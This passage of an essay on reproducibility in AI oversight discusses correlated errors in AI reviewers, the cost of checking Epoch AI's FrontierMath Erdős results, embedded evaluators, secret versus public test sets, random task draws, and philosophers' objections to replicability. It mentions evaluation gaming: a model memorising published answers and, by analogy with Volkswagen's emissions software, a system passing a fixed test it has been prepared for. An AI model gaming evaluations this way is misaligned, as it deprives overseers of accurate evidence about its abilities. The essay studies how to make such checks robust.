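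AI reviewers are less reliable than this, since they can reject good work as well as accept bad work. If a reviewer is right two thirds of the time, a majority of 101 independent reviews is wrong less than one time in a thousand. But 101 answers from the same model aren't independent if the model has a blind spot. If it misjudges a certain kind of argument two thirds of the time, the majority is almost certain to be wrong about such arguments, and adding more votes makes that error even more likely.

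An overseer should ask how large the chance of an error can be, and whether the checks could all fail for the same reason. Determinism is more useful after something has gone wrong, when it helps the overseer find the cause and test the correction. A randomised check can help in the same way if the checker records the random choices.

### Who has the model and the money

Few people can re-run an expensive result, even when the method is public. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, gives the costs of the Erdős test. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with more money, and solved three more. The five solutions took over $220,000 of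 computing across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

The published costs of the 14 successful attempts add up to only about $4,600. Most of the rest of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 at 56 other problems. A failed attempt leaves no proof to check, so a sceptic who wants to know whether the model would fail again has to pay for another search.

A second benchmark run would probably give the same score. On the two problems that counted, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts, and none cost more than $271. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300. But outsiders would struggle to confirm this even if they had the $20,000, because Epoch AI used a pre-release version of the model. They have the test software and the problems, but the version OpenAI sells may behave differently, and OpenAI may eventually withdraw that too.

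Epoch AI's test is still far more open than most announcements of AI results in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Epoch AI fixed its list of problems in advance and reported the failures, so readers can at least work out a success rate, even if they can't afford to check it.

An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company, could get around both obstacles by using the unreleased model on the company's own GPUs. How much the evaluator can repeat depends on the terms of access. An evaluator with permission to query the model can draw new samples and try new questions. An auditor who sees only documents and procedures can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised, but not what another run would show. In either case, everyone else has to trust the report. Evaluators could reduce the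 need for trust by publishing their exact questions and methods, so that others can repeat the tests if the company releases the model.

### Tests that people can prepare for

A test that stays the same is easy to repeat but also easy to prepare for. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut emissions during it. The cars would have passed again if another laboratory had repeated the test. Researchers in the United States noticed the problem when they measured the exhaust on the road.

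AI models may learn the answers to a public test from published solutions, even if nobody intends it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the results page for one such test, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month accounted for many of them. A model trained after that may remember the answers. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all the models on the rest. This is fair, but it leaves fewer problems in the test as more are solved.

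Another remedy is to keep the questions secret. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, another set of difficult mathematics problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that the company had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest group, with their solutions. Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, and five of them were among those 20. OpenAI's access therefore doesn't seem to have helped the model, though eight problems are too few to be sure. (Each run solved six problems, but only four were the same, so equal scores concealed quite different results.)

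When test questions are secret, outsiders can't repeat the test or look for mistakes in it. One compromise, modeled on Freivalds' check, is to make the method public but keep the random draw unknown to everyone until the work is finished. A regulator could write 10,000 tasks, wait until the company submits its model, and then draw 300 of them at random. If the model fails a tenth of the tasks in the pool, the chance that it passes all 300 is practically zero. If the regulator had published a fixed list of 300 in advance, the company could have corrected the failures on that list and no others. After the test, the regulator can publish the tasks it drew and never use them again.

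### Leonelli and Guttinger's objection

Some philosophers think people make too much of reproducibility in general. Leonelli argues that getting the same result by the same method is a sensible standard only when researchers have a great deal of control, as in software development and clinical trials. An anthropologist who lives with a community for a year has very little control, and others in the field expect that another anthropologist would notice different things. Anthropologists instead describe how they collected their data, including their own circumstances and mood, so that readers can judge how these affected the findings.

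Leonelli also thinks that demanding reproducibility can do harm. It may encourage researchers to write general protocols that leave out the peculiarities of their own laboratory, which often explain the result. Some evidence, such as a unique archaeological find, is valuable because nobody can get it again.

Guttinger (2020), in *The limits of replicability*, calls this position the "new localism" and largely supports it. If the standard doesn't apply to a field, he says, even an 80% failure rate for replications might mean the field is working normally. But he finds it hard to say where the standard stops applying. Several philosophers draw the line at living things, which change with their history, but Guttinger points out that genomes and other large molecules also carry traces of their past.

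He also describes animal researchers who still pursue replication. They concluded that using identical cages was part of the problem, because a result might then depend on that one kind of cage. They now deliberately mix strains and housing conditions. Simulations suggest that spreading an experiment over several laboratories could raise the rate of successful replication from 50% to 80%.

Sikorski and Andreoletti (2023), in *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences*, use the animal researchers as evidence against Leonelli. They accept that replication may be impossible in some fields that don't do experiments, and that a single replication can mislead. But they argue that if most of a long series of good replications fail to support an experimental result, the result is either false or true only in such narrow conditions that it is of little use. That seems right for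 claims such as "this drug lowers blood pressure", which are meant to apply to new patients.

John Norton argues that a replication is only as convincing as the background facts that scientists bring to it. For instance, successful replications of a study on the healing power of prayer didn't persuade the scientific community. *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction* replies with cases from science and medicine in which people accepted a fact solely because it kept replicating.

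Leonelli and Guttinger mainly consider whether research is good, but an overseer must also consider whether the producer is lying. The anthropologist's account of the fieldwork helps a reader who believes it, but it comes from the person whose honesty is in question. An AI company's description of its own tests has the same weakness. Vetted access and shared work help an overseer more because they let other people see the evidence for themselves.

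Their objection is stronger as a warning about what overseers choose to look at. A regulator who accepts only results that anyone can re-run will have plenty of evidence about proofs and fixed tests, but much less about how hundreds of agents behave together on a real network, where the evidence may come from a single incident and the logs that survived.
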